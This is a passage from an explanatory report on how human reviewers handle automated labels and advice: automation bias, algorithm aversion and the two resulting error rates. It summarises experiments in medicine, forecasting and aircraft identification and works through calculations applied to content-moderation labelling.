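The dataset still improves, because the fall in the classifier's errors outweighs the rise in u. A smaller upgrade could make the dataset worse. If it reduced the classifier's error rate from 5% to 4% while u rose from 30% to 50%, surviving errors per 1,000 posts would increase from 15 to 20.

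The last row of the table suggests why such habits are hard to break. A wrong label that the reviewer misses looks the same to her as a right one. She would think the second classifier was wrong on about 0.4% of posts when it was wrong on 2%, and this would give her reason to check even less. Romeo and Conti note that visible failures, particularly the first, can reduce trust sharply, but a failure that nobody notices has no such effect.

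In a study of 45 people interpreting reconnaissance photographs, Duan and colleagues (2024) found that users may transfer trust from one AI system to the next, which they seldom do with human teammates. Reviewers could therefore trust a new classifier because the previous one worked well. Nourani and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. A reviewer who starts with the posts that are easiest for a classifier to label may form the same favourable impression.

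But perceived reliability cannot fully explain why people accept wrong labels, because the students in the flight task underestimated their monitor's reliability and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

### Does expertise protect people?

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists at three levels of experience assign mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. The radiologists first saw a category that supposedly came from an AI, and some of these suggestions were deliberately wrong. Romeo and Conti report the radiologists' accuracy as follows.

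| Experience | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct, so experience mattered mainly when it was wrong. Even then, the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time. Because BI-RADS has more than two categories, a wrong answer need not match the AI's, so the error rates give only an upper limit on u, about 80% for the least experienced group and 55% for the most experienced.

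Bond and colleagues (2018) saw similar falls when 30 physicians interpreted ECGs. Wrong automated diagnoses reduced accuracy from 85% to 42% among physicians training in cardiology and from 86% to 27% among the others. Kim and colleagues (2025) studied nine radiologists diagnosing brain aneurysms. False alarms from an AI affected their diagnoses, but the most experienced radiologists remained the most accurate and consistent. Kücking and colleagues (2024) tested 210 nurses and physicians on wound assessment. Participants were less likely to accept false recommendations if they had better diagnostic skills or specific training in wound care, and more likely if they saw more benefit in AI.

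Experience seems to offer less protection against omissions. In the mammography experiment, less experienced radiologists were more likely to accept a category that overstated the risk, but errors of omission were similar at all three experience levels. Jovchevski and colleagues mention that the 1998 study of pilots found more omission errors among the experienced ones. A possible reason is that experts can disagree with a wrong suggestion but have no cue to look when a suggestion is missing. Matzen and colleagues (2024) also found that, in general visual searches, people had more trouble detecting targets the AI had missed than rejecting its false alarms.

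Reviewers' knowledge of AI, as distinct from their knowledge of the task, may affect whether they accept wrong labels. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 people to identify aircraft with AI advice. People who knew very little about AI tended to resist the advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew the most came closest to relying on it appropriately. A short introduction to AI could therefore make some reviewers more likely to accept its mistakes.

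### Can accepting a wrong answer still be rational?

A common objection to these experiments is that researchers plant far more errors than a useful product would make. The automated diagnoses in Bond and colleagues' ECG study were wrong half the time, as was the guidance in Pearson and colleagues' study of faces. Participants may expect the advice to be about as reliable as the software they already use. If so, following it is sensible given what they know, and the experimenters have tricked them.

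High error rates exaggerate the harm per session, but their effect on u is less clear. Participants who don't realise how poor the aid is may accept too much, while those who notice its frequent mistakes may become more suspicious than people using a good system at work. Laboratory values of u could therefore be too high or too low, so a team cannot apply them directly to a classifier with a different error rate.

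The flight task, with failures on 12 events in 100, is less vulnerable to the objection. Its results also show how strong the case for using an imperfect aid can be. For each event that it handled correctly, the monitor gained the students about 0.127 correct responses. Each failure cost them about 0.516. Suppose the students' habits stayed the same, every event mattered equally and the failures divided evenly between silences and wrong instructions. The aid would then be worth having until its failure rate reached:

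0.127 ÷ (0.127 + 0.516) ≈ 20%

A student would therefore have done better with the monitor than without it. But she could have used it and still checked the gauges, which she knew were accurate. Skipping that check would be easier to defend if it had helped students with the joystick task, but their performance shows no sign that it did.

The objection is harder to answer when people cannot tell who is right. Jovchevski and colleagues consider whether the pathologists in Rosbach's study deferred because they had little confidence in their own estimates. They reply that people trust a system too much when they rely on it more than its abilities warrant, however unsure they feel. Their example is a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular income is creditworthy. An AI labels the applicant high risk. The officer knows that the AI's data contain too few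 gig workers, but he accepts the label because the AI has usually been right.

The loan officer's decision looks biased because he has a specific reason to distrust the AI about this applicant. The pathologists' results don't show that they had a comparable reason. Of their 67 switches, 38 did harm and 29 helped, a difference small enough to arise by chance, so these numbers alone don't establish that switching was a bad policy. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people on a task that people can't verify in a reasonable time. Their case for strong automation bias is therefore more convincing where the person had a usable clue that the system was wrong.

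### Which explanation fits best

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants, and identified trust and task complexity as the main drivers of automation bias. But in a study of 223 dermatologists by Küper and colleagues (2025), trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in reliance, appropriate or not. Gaube and colleagues (2021) found that radiologists rated advice lower when it supposedly came from an AI, but relied on it anyway.

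Three of the studies in the review found no automation bias and proposed confirmation bias instead, meaning that people accept advice that agrees with what they already think. Selten and colleagues (2023) studied police officers, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) studied mental health diagnoses, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments on decisions about teachers' contracts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's participants were more inclined to follow a low algorithmic score and end a contract if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name rather than a Dutch one. A reviewer who already believes that any post containing a slur is hate speech would accept the label on the bus post, and would probably have chosen it without the classifier. Confirmation bias can raise u, but it doesn't explain why people abandon a correct answer they have already given, as some of the pathologists did.

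People can also follow a system even when they distrust it and check its output. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted the reliability of tools that predict reoffending, but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk. An annotator whose employer questions every disagreement with the classifier has a similar reason to accept its labels. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" partly because it hides these different causes and can lead organisations to choose training or new procedures that don't address all of them.

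Failure to check is the best-supported explanation for most of these errors. It accounts for the difference between the flight task, where students had to look at the gauges, and the imaginary emergencies, where they had both sources in front of them and showed no general preference for the computer. Whether people check depends partly on their trust in the system and the effort required. The authority explanation is still needed when people form their own view and then give it up, as in Klingbeil and colleagues' game, but the clearest examples of this come from tasks in which checking was difficult or impossible. This predicts that label reviewers will catch obvious errors and miss those that require interpretation, as the people checking greenhouse-gas figures did.

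## Why do people override automated labels that are right?

The reviewer who changed the correct label on the veiled threat had just seen the classifier mislabel the bus post. The best-known explanation for a decision like hers is that people quickly lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. But she may have preferred her own judgement to anyone else's, thought that a machine cannot recognise a threat, or noticed something she believed the classifier had missed.

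Most of the evidence comes from forecasting, where psychologists can check people's choices against known outcomes. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average.

### Confidence after a visible mistake

In the first of the 2015 experiments, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers. They predicted how successful real students had been, as a percentile of their class, from information such as test scores, interview quality and work experience. The participants knew that a statistical model was predicting the same outcomes from the same information.

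The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. The first group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. The second saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true results, the third made its own forecasts and also saw the model's, and the fourth had no practice round. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at one dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

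Four more experiments varied the task, the payment or the human alternative to the model.

| Participants | What they forecast | Human alternative | Model's average error | Humans' average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 361 | Business students' percentiles | Own forecasts | 22.1 | 26.6 |
| 206 | Business students' percentiles | Own forecasts | 22.6 | 28.6 |
| 410 | US states' ranks by airline passengers | Own forecasts | 4.5 | 8.9 |
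| 1,036 | US states' ranks by airline passengers | Own forecasts | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 354 | Business students' percentiles | Another participant's forecasts | 22.0 | 26.6 |

On average, participants in every group would have earned more with the model. Yet in all four experiments that compared groups, people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it. This was true even of people who had seen both the model's and the human's forecasts, 83% of whom had seen the model do better. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only that 83%, the effect remained clear in three experiments, but in the smaller airline experiment it could have been due to chance.

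They use a driver to illustrate their explanation that people lose trust in algorithms faster than in humans. If her own detour makes her 20 minutes late, she will probably shrug it off, but she may stop relying on a GPS that sends her the same way. Participants' confidence ratings, on a five-point scale, fit this explanation. The table compares the ratings of people who saw only one forecaster perform with those of people who saw neither.

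| Experiment | Fall in confidence in the model | Fall in confidence in the human |
|---|---|---|
| Business students, own forecasts | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Airline passengers, smaller experiment | 0.06 | −0.05 (a slight rise) |
| Airline passengers, larger experiment | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Business students, another participant's forecasts | 0.44 | 0.32 |

Confidence in the model fell further than confidence in the human forecaster each time, even though the model's errors were smaller. But when the human forecaster was another participant, confidence in that person fell almost three quarters as much as confidence in the model. Some of the leniency towards human forecasters may therefore be participants' leniency towards their own forecasts.

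Participants may also have expected too much of the model at first. In the larger airline experiment, people with no practice expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank about 17. The true figures were 6 and 2. People who watched the model lowered their estimate for it to 15, and people who practised lowered their estimate for themselves to 8. The estimate for the model dropped by more states because it started higher, but both estimates fell by about half, so on this measure people learned about as much from their own mistakes as from the model's.

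Losing some confidence in an imperfect model is reasonable. But people who had watched the model were about equally confident in it and in the human forecaster, and most of them still chose the human, which was the worse choice. Across the experiments, most people chose the model only if they were more confident in it than in the human.

### When people can adjust the forecast

In the 2015 experiments, participants had to use the model's output unchanged or not use it at all. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would use an imperfect model if they could change some of its output. Participants predicted high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, knowing that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

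In the first experiment, only 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged. This rose to 76% among people who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% among people who could completely overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, and about 70% chose it when they could adjust them. That share was almost the same whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, so people seem to want some control but not to care much how little they get.

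A third experiment measured how much the adjustments reduced accuracy. Participants made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned their average error, and then chose a method for ten more. Their results in the second round were as follows.

| Method chosen | Average distance from the model's forecast | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecasts unchanged | 0 | 18.2 |
| Adjust by up to 10 percentiles | 5.0 | 17.9 |
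| Adjust freely | 7.7 | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | not reported for the whole group | 24.5 |

Limited adjustment did not measurably increase error. Free adjustment increased error by about two percentiles, or 11%, but was still more accurate than the forecasts people made alone. Participants chose these methods themselves, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In the first round, when the researchers assigned methods at random, free adjustment also produced larger errors than using the model's forecasts unchanged, while limited adjustment made no clear difference.

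Giving people some control over a model can reduce the average error because more of them use it. A rough calculation combines the shares of people who used the model in the first experiment with the errors from the third. If 32% used a model they could not change and the rest relied on their own judgment, the average error would be about 22.5 percentiles. If 76% used a model they could adjust by up to 10 percentiles, it would be about 19.5.

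The third experiment also suggests that people don't always abandon a model after learning that it errs. Once they had seen their average error, more than 80% of participants in every group chose to keep using the model in some form. Of those who had adjusted its forecasts in the first round, 30% were willing to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who couldn't adjust it. The comparison is not quite fair, because people who couldn't adjust the model made no forecasts in the first round and so couldn't learn how large their own errors were.

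### Distrust of algorithms or of all advice

People who ignore an algorithm might ignore a colleague just as readily, so in their photograph test Logg and colleagues gave participants identical advice and attributed it to either an algorithm or other people. They then repeated the comparison with tasks that seem less suited to a machine. When people predicted the chart positions of pop songs, they gave the advice an average weight of 0.37 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.21 if they thought it came from other people. When they predicted how much a stranger would enjoy a date, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the dating experiment, but on average they expected people to give the algorithm's advice less weight than other people's.

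The preference for algorithms shrinks when the alternative is the participant's own judgement. Using the airline task from 2015, Logg and colleagues had 403 people choose whose forecast would determine their pay, before anyone had seen a forecast. Of those choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. Both groups were equally confident in the algorithm, but people rated their own forecasts above a stranger's, so the 22-point difference reflects their confidence in themselves.

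One of the 2015 experiments also supports this explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than five. These participants were more confident in their own forecasts but not in the model's, and they chose the model less often. Reviewers may therefore override labels more often when the labeling looks easy, whether or not they are more accurate than the classifier.

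People are also more willing to use another person's forecasts when they can adjust them. In a further experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, allowing adjustments of up to five percentiles raised the share of participants who used another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who used a statistical model from 46% to 69%. But a preference for one's own judgement does not fully explain why people reject models. In the last of the 2015 experiments, participants had to choose between the model and a stranger, and those who had seen the model err were still more likely to choose the stranger.

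People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still use it too little. Logg and colleagues told 671 people how each adviser had produced an estimate. The human adviser was one person picked at random, so participants would have done best to move about halfway towards that person's answer, a weight of about 0.5. The algorithm had averaged 314 people's estimates, so they would have done best to adopt its answer, a weight of 1. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. They showed algorithm appreciation, but their weights were too low by 0.26 for the person and by 0.66 for the algorithm.

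### A chance of a perfect answer

Some people may reject a better forecaster because they care more about being exactly right than about keeping their errors small. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, call this diminishing sensitivity to error. To them, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12.

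Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, describes such preferences with a penalty function, which assigns a degree of dissatisfaction to each size of error. The expected penalty is then:

expected penalty = sum over all errors of (probability of the error × penalty for it)

Suppose a model is always off by 4 points, while a person is exactly right half the time and off by 10 points the other half. The model's average error is 4 and the person's is 5. But if the penalty is the square root of the error, the model's expected penalty is √4 = 2 and the person's is 0.5 × √10 ≈ 1.6. Anyone who penalizes errors this way would choose the person, even though the person's average error is larger.

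To test the idea, Dietvorst and Bharti varied how unpredictable a task was. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, but its chance of a perfect forecast fell as the task became less predictable. Any other forecaster's chance fell too, yet participants became more likely to rely on themselves. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm did better on average, because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

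The 2015 results fit this explanation less well. In the larger airline experiment, participants in every group thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Among those who believed this, 63% of people who hadn't seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. The wish for a perfect answer cannot explain that drop. It may explain why people avoid algorithms in very uncertain tasks, but not why seeing an algorithm make a mistake puts them off.

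Dietvorst also argues that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether an algorithm meets a target, when they should ask whether it does better than a human. Chicago Booth describes an experiment in which participants kept using human forecasts after learning that the algorithm usually missed their performance goal, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. A project manager who scraps a classifier for being "only" 90% accurate, without measuring how accurate the annotators are, is judging it in the same way.

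### Tasks that seem to need a human

People may also reject an algorithm because they think the task calls for intuition or feeling. Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective. Making the task seem more objective reduced this reluctance. In a field test that Boston University describes, people were more likely to click on an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice when it presented dating as something to approach with quantitative data. Making the algorithm seem more able to handle emotion also increased its use for subjective tasks. Their research included four online experiments with more than 1,400 people and two field studies with more than 56,000.

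Logg and colleagues' dating experiment is compatible with this, even though people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to other people's in about as subjective a task as the researchers could devise. People can trust algorithms less with romance than with arithmetic and still trust them more than a group of strangers. Their trust also depends on who else is giving advice. Logg and colleagues cite research in which people preferred recommendations for books, films and jokes from their friends, who know their tastes, to those from an algorithm.

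A content reviewer who thinks that recognising a threat means sensing menace has more reason to discount the classifier, even before it makes any mistakes, than one who thinks it means applying a written definition. Two reviewers could therefore treat the same suggestion differently because one read the guidelines as rules and the other read them as a description of a feeling.

### Believing that one knows more than the model

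Overriding a label makes sense if the reviewer has information that the model lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues note that people with important information that an algorithm lacks can sometimes improve its forecasts by making large adjustments. The reviewer who knows that the guidelines exempt quoted abuse has such information about the bus post.

In the 2015 experiments, participants had no more information than the model, and the instructions made this clear. They still rated people above the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They also rated people as better at detecting exceptions in the business-school task, but not when ranking states by airline passengers. People seem more willing to believe in exceptions when judging individuals. These ratings were exploratory, so they don't show that the beliefs caused anyone to reject the model.

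Expertise can strengthen such beliefs without justifying them. Logg and colleagues compared 70 professionals who worked on US national security with 301 members of the public on four tasks, two of them geopolitical forecasts. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from people or algorithms. Their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when both groups had advice from an algorithm. The groups also differed in many other ways (67 of the 70 professionals were men, for instance), so expertise may not be the only cause.

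Reviewers who correctly identify a model's weakness can still add errors by acting on it if the model is usually right. Suppose a classifier mislabels 50 posts in 1,000, and a reviewer notices that it is less accurate on sarcastic posts. Sarcasm appears in 60% of the posts it mislabels and 10% of those it labels correctly. If she changes the label on every sarcastic post, she corrects 30 errors and introduces 95. Sarcasm is six times as common among the wrong labels as among the right ones, but about three quarters of her overrides are mistakes. For her rule to reduce errors, sarcasm would have to be more than 19 times as common among the wrong labels, because the classifier gets 19 posts right for every one it gets wrong.

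A reviewer can make this mistake without disliking machines. She would make it with an equally accurate human colleague's labels if she focused on how well the clue fits the errors and forgot how rare the errors are. A team could mistake the resulting overrides for algorithm aversion.

### From forecasts to class labels

The main experiments used numerical forecasts, and none of the experiments asked people to accept or reject a class label. Almost every numerical forecast is wrong by some amount. The business-school model was off by about 22 percentiles on average, so participants who watched it saw an error nearly every time. A reviewer working with a classifier that is 90% accurate would see far fewer errors and might lose less confidence in it.

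She also has to find the errors herself. Participants in the 2015 experiments saw the true answer after each practice forecast, whereas an annotator usually sees only the model's suggestion and her own opinion. Suppose there are two classes, the classifier mislabels 10% of posts, she misjudges 15%, and their mistakes are independent. If she reads every post carefully, she will disagree with the classifier on 220 posts in 1,000. She will think it made 220 errors when it made 100, and she will be wrong in 135 of the 220 disagreements. Reviewers who check thoroughly but judge less accurately than the model can therefore lose confidence in it because of labels that were right.

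The wish for a perfect answer probably matters less in labelling. When there are only two classes, a label is either right or wrong, so whoever is more likely to be right also has the lower expected error. A reviewer who wants above all to be exactly right therefore has no reason to override a more accurate model, unless she wrongly believes she is more accurate. The preference could still matter for graded labels, such as a severity score from one to ten.

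Some studies of tasks that seem subjective measure trust or interest in a service, which is even less like changing a label. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) describe a "softer" form of aversion, in which people prefer human decision-makers in the abstract, without clear evidence about who performs better. An annotator could have that preference and still confirm most suggestions, because the interface makes agreeing easier than objecting. In the forecasting experiments, by contrast, neither option was the default.

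How far people depart from a model's answer also depends on whether they see it before giving their own. In the first experiment of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, one group saw the model's forecast before making each of their own and could depart from it as much as they liked, much as annotators can with pre-annotated labels. Their final forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing the model's answer. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that the first group anchored on the model's forecasts. Pre-annotation may likewise reduce both correct and mistaken overrides.

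People's preference for their own judgement is the explanation most likely to apply to class labels. It doesn't depend on feedback or on the size of an error, and it fits the knee-scan study, in which radiologists made nearly all their wrong overrides by keeping their first answer. The case for a lasting reaction to visible mistakes is weaker. Logg and colleagues describe research by Dijkstra in which people judged arguments about logic problems, a task closer to accepting or rejecting a label than forecasting is. Participants agreed with an argument more often when it was attributed to an "expert system" than to a person, and still did so after seeing the system err.

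## Which of the two errors is more common?

"More common" can refer to rates or to counts, and the two can give opposite answers. The three medical studies whose error rates appear earlier, from the analysis by Campagner and colleagues, measured both errors in the same clinicians. In all three, u was higher than o, so clinicians were more likely to accept a wrong AI answer than to change a right one. The results differ when mistakes are counted per 100 cases.

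| Study | u | o | Wrong answers accepted per 100 cases | Right answers changed per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 34% | 20% | 7 | 16 |
| Spinal X-rays | 14% | 11% | 3 | 9 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 58% | 5% | 16 | 4 |

If a model is wrong on 10% of items, overcorrections outnumber undercorrections whenever reviewers change correct labels at more than one ninth of the rate at which they accept wrong ones. Overcorrection can therefore be the more common error even among reviewers who trust the model.

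Comparing the two errors requires studies that observed both in the same people, because a value of u from one laboratory and a value of o from another would come from different tasks, models and people.

### Cadets and aircraft

In one such study, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. In each of ten test rounds, they had a few seconds to identify an aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

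The main comparison used only AI advice from the five easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough for participants to check it.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch to right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

Kahn and colleagues call the first error automation bias and the second algorithm aversion. By their count, aversion was five times as common as automation bias among the public and eleven times as common among the cadets.

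These figures are hard to interpret because they are percentages of all the trials, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. When the researchers analysed only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimated chance of following it was 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

If about half the advice was right, the figure for rejecting right advice also doubles, to roughly 90%. That is implausibly high, probably because the researchers counted advice as followed only when a participant switched to the recommended answer. If someone first answered "enemy" and kept that answer after the AI recommended it too, the trial probably counted as algorithm aversion.

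The number of trials supports this reading. Each participant completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so the public should have produced about 1,560 AI-advised trials and the cadets about 524. These totals are close to the numbers analysed. Excluding trials in which the advice matched the first answer would have made the numbers much smaller.

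A rough correction is to assume that half the advice was right and that first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, where the public scored 52% and the cadets 77%. About 414 of the public's 718 "rejections" and about 199 of the cadets' 229 would then be cases of simple agreement.

| Share of all analysed trials | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice | 9% | 4% |
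| Rejected right advice, as published | 45% | 44% |
| Rejected right advice, after the rough correction | 19% | 6% |

After the correction, rejecting right advice is still the more common error, but by a factor of about two or less. The cadets also make both errors less often than the public, whereas the published figures show them no better than the public at accepting right advice. The corrected figures depend on how accurate first answers are assumed to be. If the public's first answers were right two thirds of the time, their 19% would fall to 12%. If time pressure made first answers less accurate than they were during practice, which had no time limit, the corrected figures would rise.

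The reluctance to switch doesn't look like a specific distrust of algorithms either. Kahn and colleagues report that the public switched in 12.1% of rounds with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice. For the cadets, the figures were 6.5% with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice. The researchers acknowledge that people may have kept their answers because they were confident in them.

Such confidence would have been justified for the cadets, because one who was right 77% of the time and ignored every suggestion would have done better than one who followed advice that was right half the time. Participants could not have known that the advice was so poor, since the researchers described some of the advisers as extensively tested. But the example shows why people who often reject correct advice are not necessarily using an adviser badly.

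The study doesn't establish why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did. Military training is one possible reason, but the cadets also took part three years later and volunteered in return for a small amount of course credit.

### Does knowing about AI help?

The public sample came from the aircraft experiment with 9,000 people mentioned earlier. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) scored each person's background in AI by combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with an intermediate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

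Horowitz and Kahn think this curve shows people moving from algorithm aversion to automation bias, and then to better judgement. They compare it to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

The curve alone cannot support that interpretation, because it counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. Switching 25% of the time could be too often if most of the contradicting advice was wrong, or too rarely if most of it was right. The top of the curve also depends on relatively few people, because three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest scores were close to 0.9.

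A separate analysis of people who changed their answers on AI advice gives better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. Among those who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than abandoned a right answer, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. But the analysis leaves out people who kept a wrong answer after receiving right advice, so it cannot show whether knowledge of AI also reduces that error.

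### Radiologists who made both mistakes

People can give a model too little weight overall and still let it mislead them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found this in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The radiologists estimated the probability that chest X-rays showed particular abnormalities, sometimes with the patient's clinical history and sometimes with an AI's probability estimates. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

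The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18% but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their average error by 4%.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of evidence:

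log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from own reading)

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the AI's prediction is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would give the AI's prediction and their own reading a weight of 1 each (b = d = 1), and would count the AI's prediction only for what it added to their own reading. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's prediction and 0.88 for their own reading.

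Suppose a radiologist's own reading suggests a 25% chance of an abnormality, or odds of 1 to 3. The AI makes a prediction that is nine times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. If the two sources were independent, the probability should rise to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would estimate only about 40%.

Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting "automation neglect". By itself, it should not make decisions worse, because a radiologist who adjusts too little still adjusts in the right direction. Yet the AI did make some assessments worse. In the model that best fits the data, radiologists also make a second mistake by treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both are based on the same X-ray.

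This mistake can move an estimate in the wrong direction. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their own estimates, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them on average. Seeing the AI's prediction improved their assessments when it indicated with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, but worsened them when the prediction was uncertain. Of the radiologists, 48% did better with the AI than without it.

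The same overlap arises in labelling. If a reviewer thinks the bus post is abusive because of the insult, and the classifier flagged it for the same reason, the classifier's label should add little to her confidence. She would be wrong to treat the label as independent evidence, even if she usually gives the classifier's labels too little weight.

The weight of 0.26 does not give an overcorrection rate, because the radiologists adjusted probabilities rather than accepting or rejecting labels. The AI was also an academic model from 2019, so the weight may differ for newer systems. The experiment does show that a reviewer's average trust is a poor guide to which errors she will make on particular items.

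### Following advice that fits a stereotype

A reviewer's errors can also depend on whom the item concerns. In their first experiment on teachers' contracts, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They found no sign that participants followed the prediction more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

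Their second experiment found the bias against minority teachers described earlier, which they call selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it fits a stereotype. The source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

In a label queue, selective adherence could raise u for one group of writers and lower it for another. Suppose a reviewer believes that posts in a certain dialect are usually abusive. She accepts 60% of the wrong "hate speech" labels on posts in that dialect and 20% of those on other posts. If the two kinds of wrong label are equally common, her overall u is 40%, which matches neither group's rate. The same belief could also lead her to change correct "not hate speech" labels on posts in the dialect, so it could cause both undercorrections and overcorrections.

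### When people and AI work together

Many experiments report only how accurate people were with an AI, without separating the two errors. They still provide some evidence about which error is more common if they also measured the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

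On average, human–AI combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The average difference from the better performer was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combinations outperformed the better performer when that was the human, but fell short when it was the AI.

When labels are either right or wrong, reviewers do worse than the AI if they spoil more labels than they repair. This can happen even when o is smaller than u. For example, if the AI is wrong on 10% of items, u is 40% and o is 8%, reviewers repair 6 labels in 100 and spoil about 7. They do slightly worse than the AI even though they are five times as likely to accept a wrong label as to change a right one. The 2024 result suggests that overrides often do more harm than good when the AI is stronger than the reviewers, but it doesn't show that people are generally averse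 to algorithms.

More recent experiments give a similar average. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

| | 2024 review | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems studied | Mostly traditional | Generative |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

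The 2026 analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 could be used to compare the human-AI combination with the better of the two alone. Results varied widely between experiments, and the outcomes included speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. The researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work. Because the two analyses agree, the earlier loss is less likely to have been peculiar to older AI systems, but neither average can be used to predict the result in a particular label queue.

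### What decides the balance

Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviewed economic experiments, mainly from 2020 to 2026, and concluded that people neither always distrust algorithms nor always defer to them. Four conditions help explain which error is likely to be more common in a given project.

The order of answers probably matters most for pre-annotation. Suppose a reviewer and a classifier disagree on 100 posts, each is right on 50, and the reviewer keeps whatever answer is already recorded 80% of the time.

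| Answer already recorded | Right model labels rejected | Wrong model labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's own | 40 | 10 |
| The classifier's | 10 | 40 |

The same habit looks like algorithm aversion in the first row and automation bias in the second. The cadets and the radiologists reading knee scans gave their own answers first, which favours rejecting advice. Pre-annotation shows the model's answer first, as did the mammography experiment in which wrong AI categories misled even very experienced radiologists. These experiments differ in too many ways to measure the effect of order, but they give good reason not to assume that people reviewing a label queue will follow wrong advice as rarely as the cadets did.

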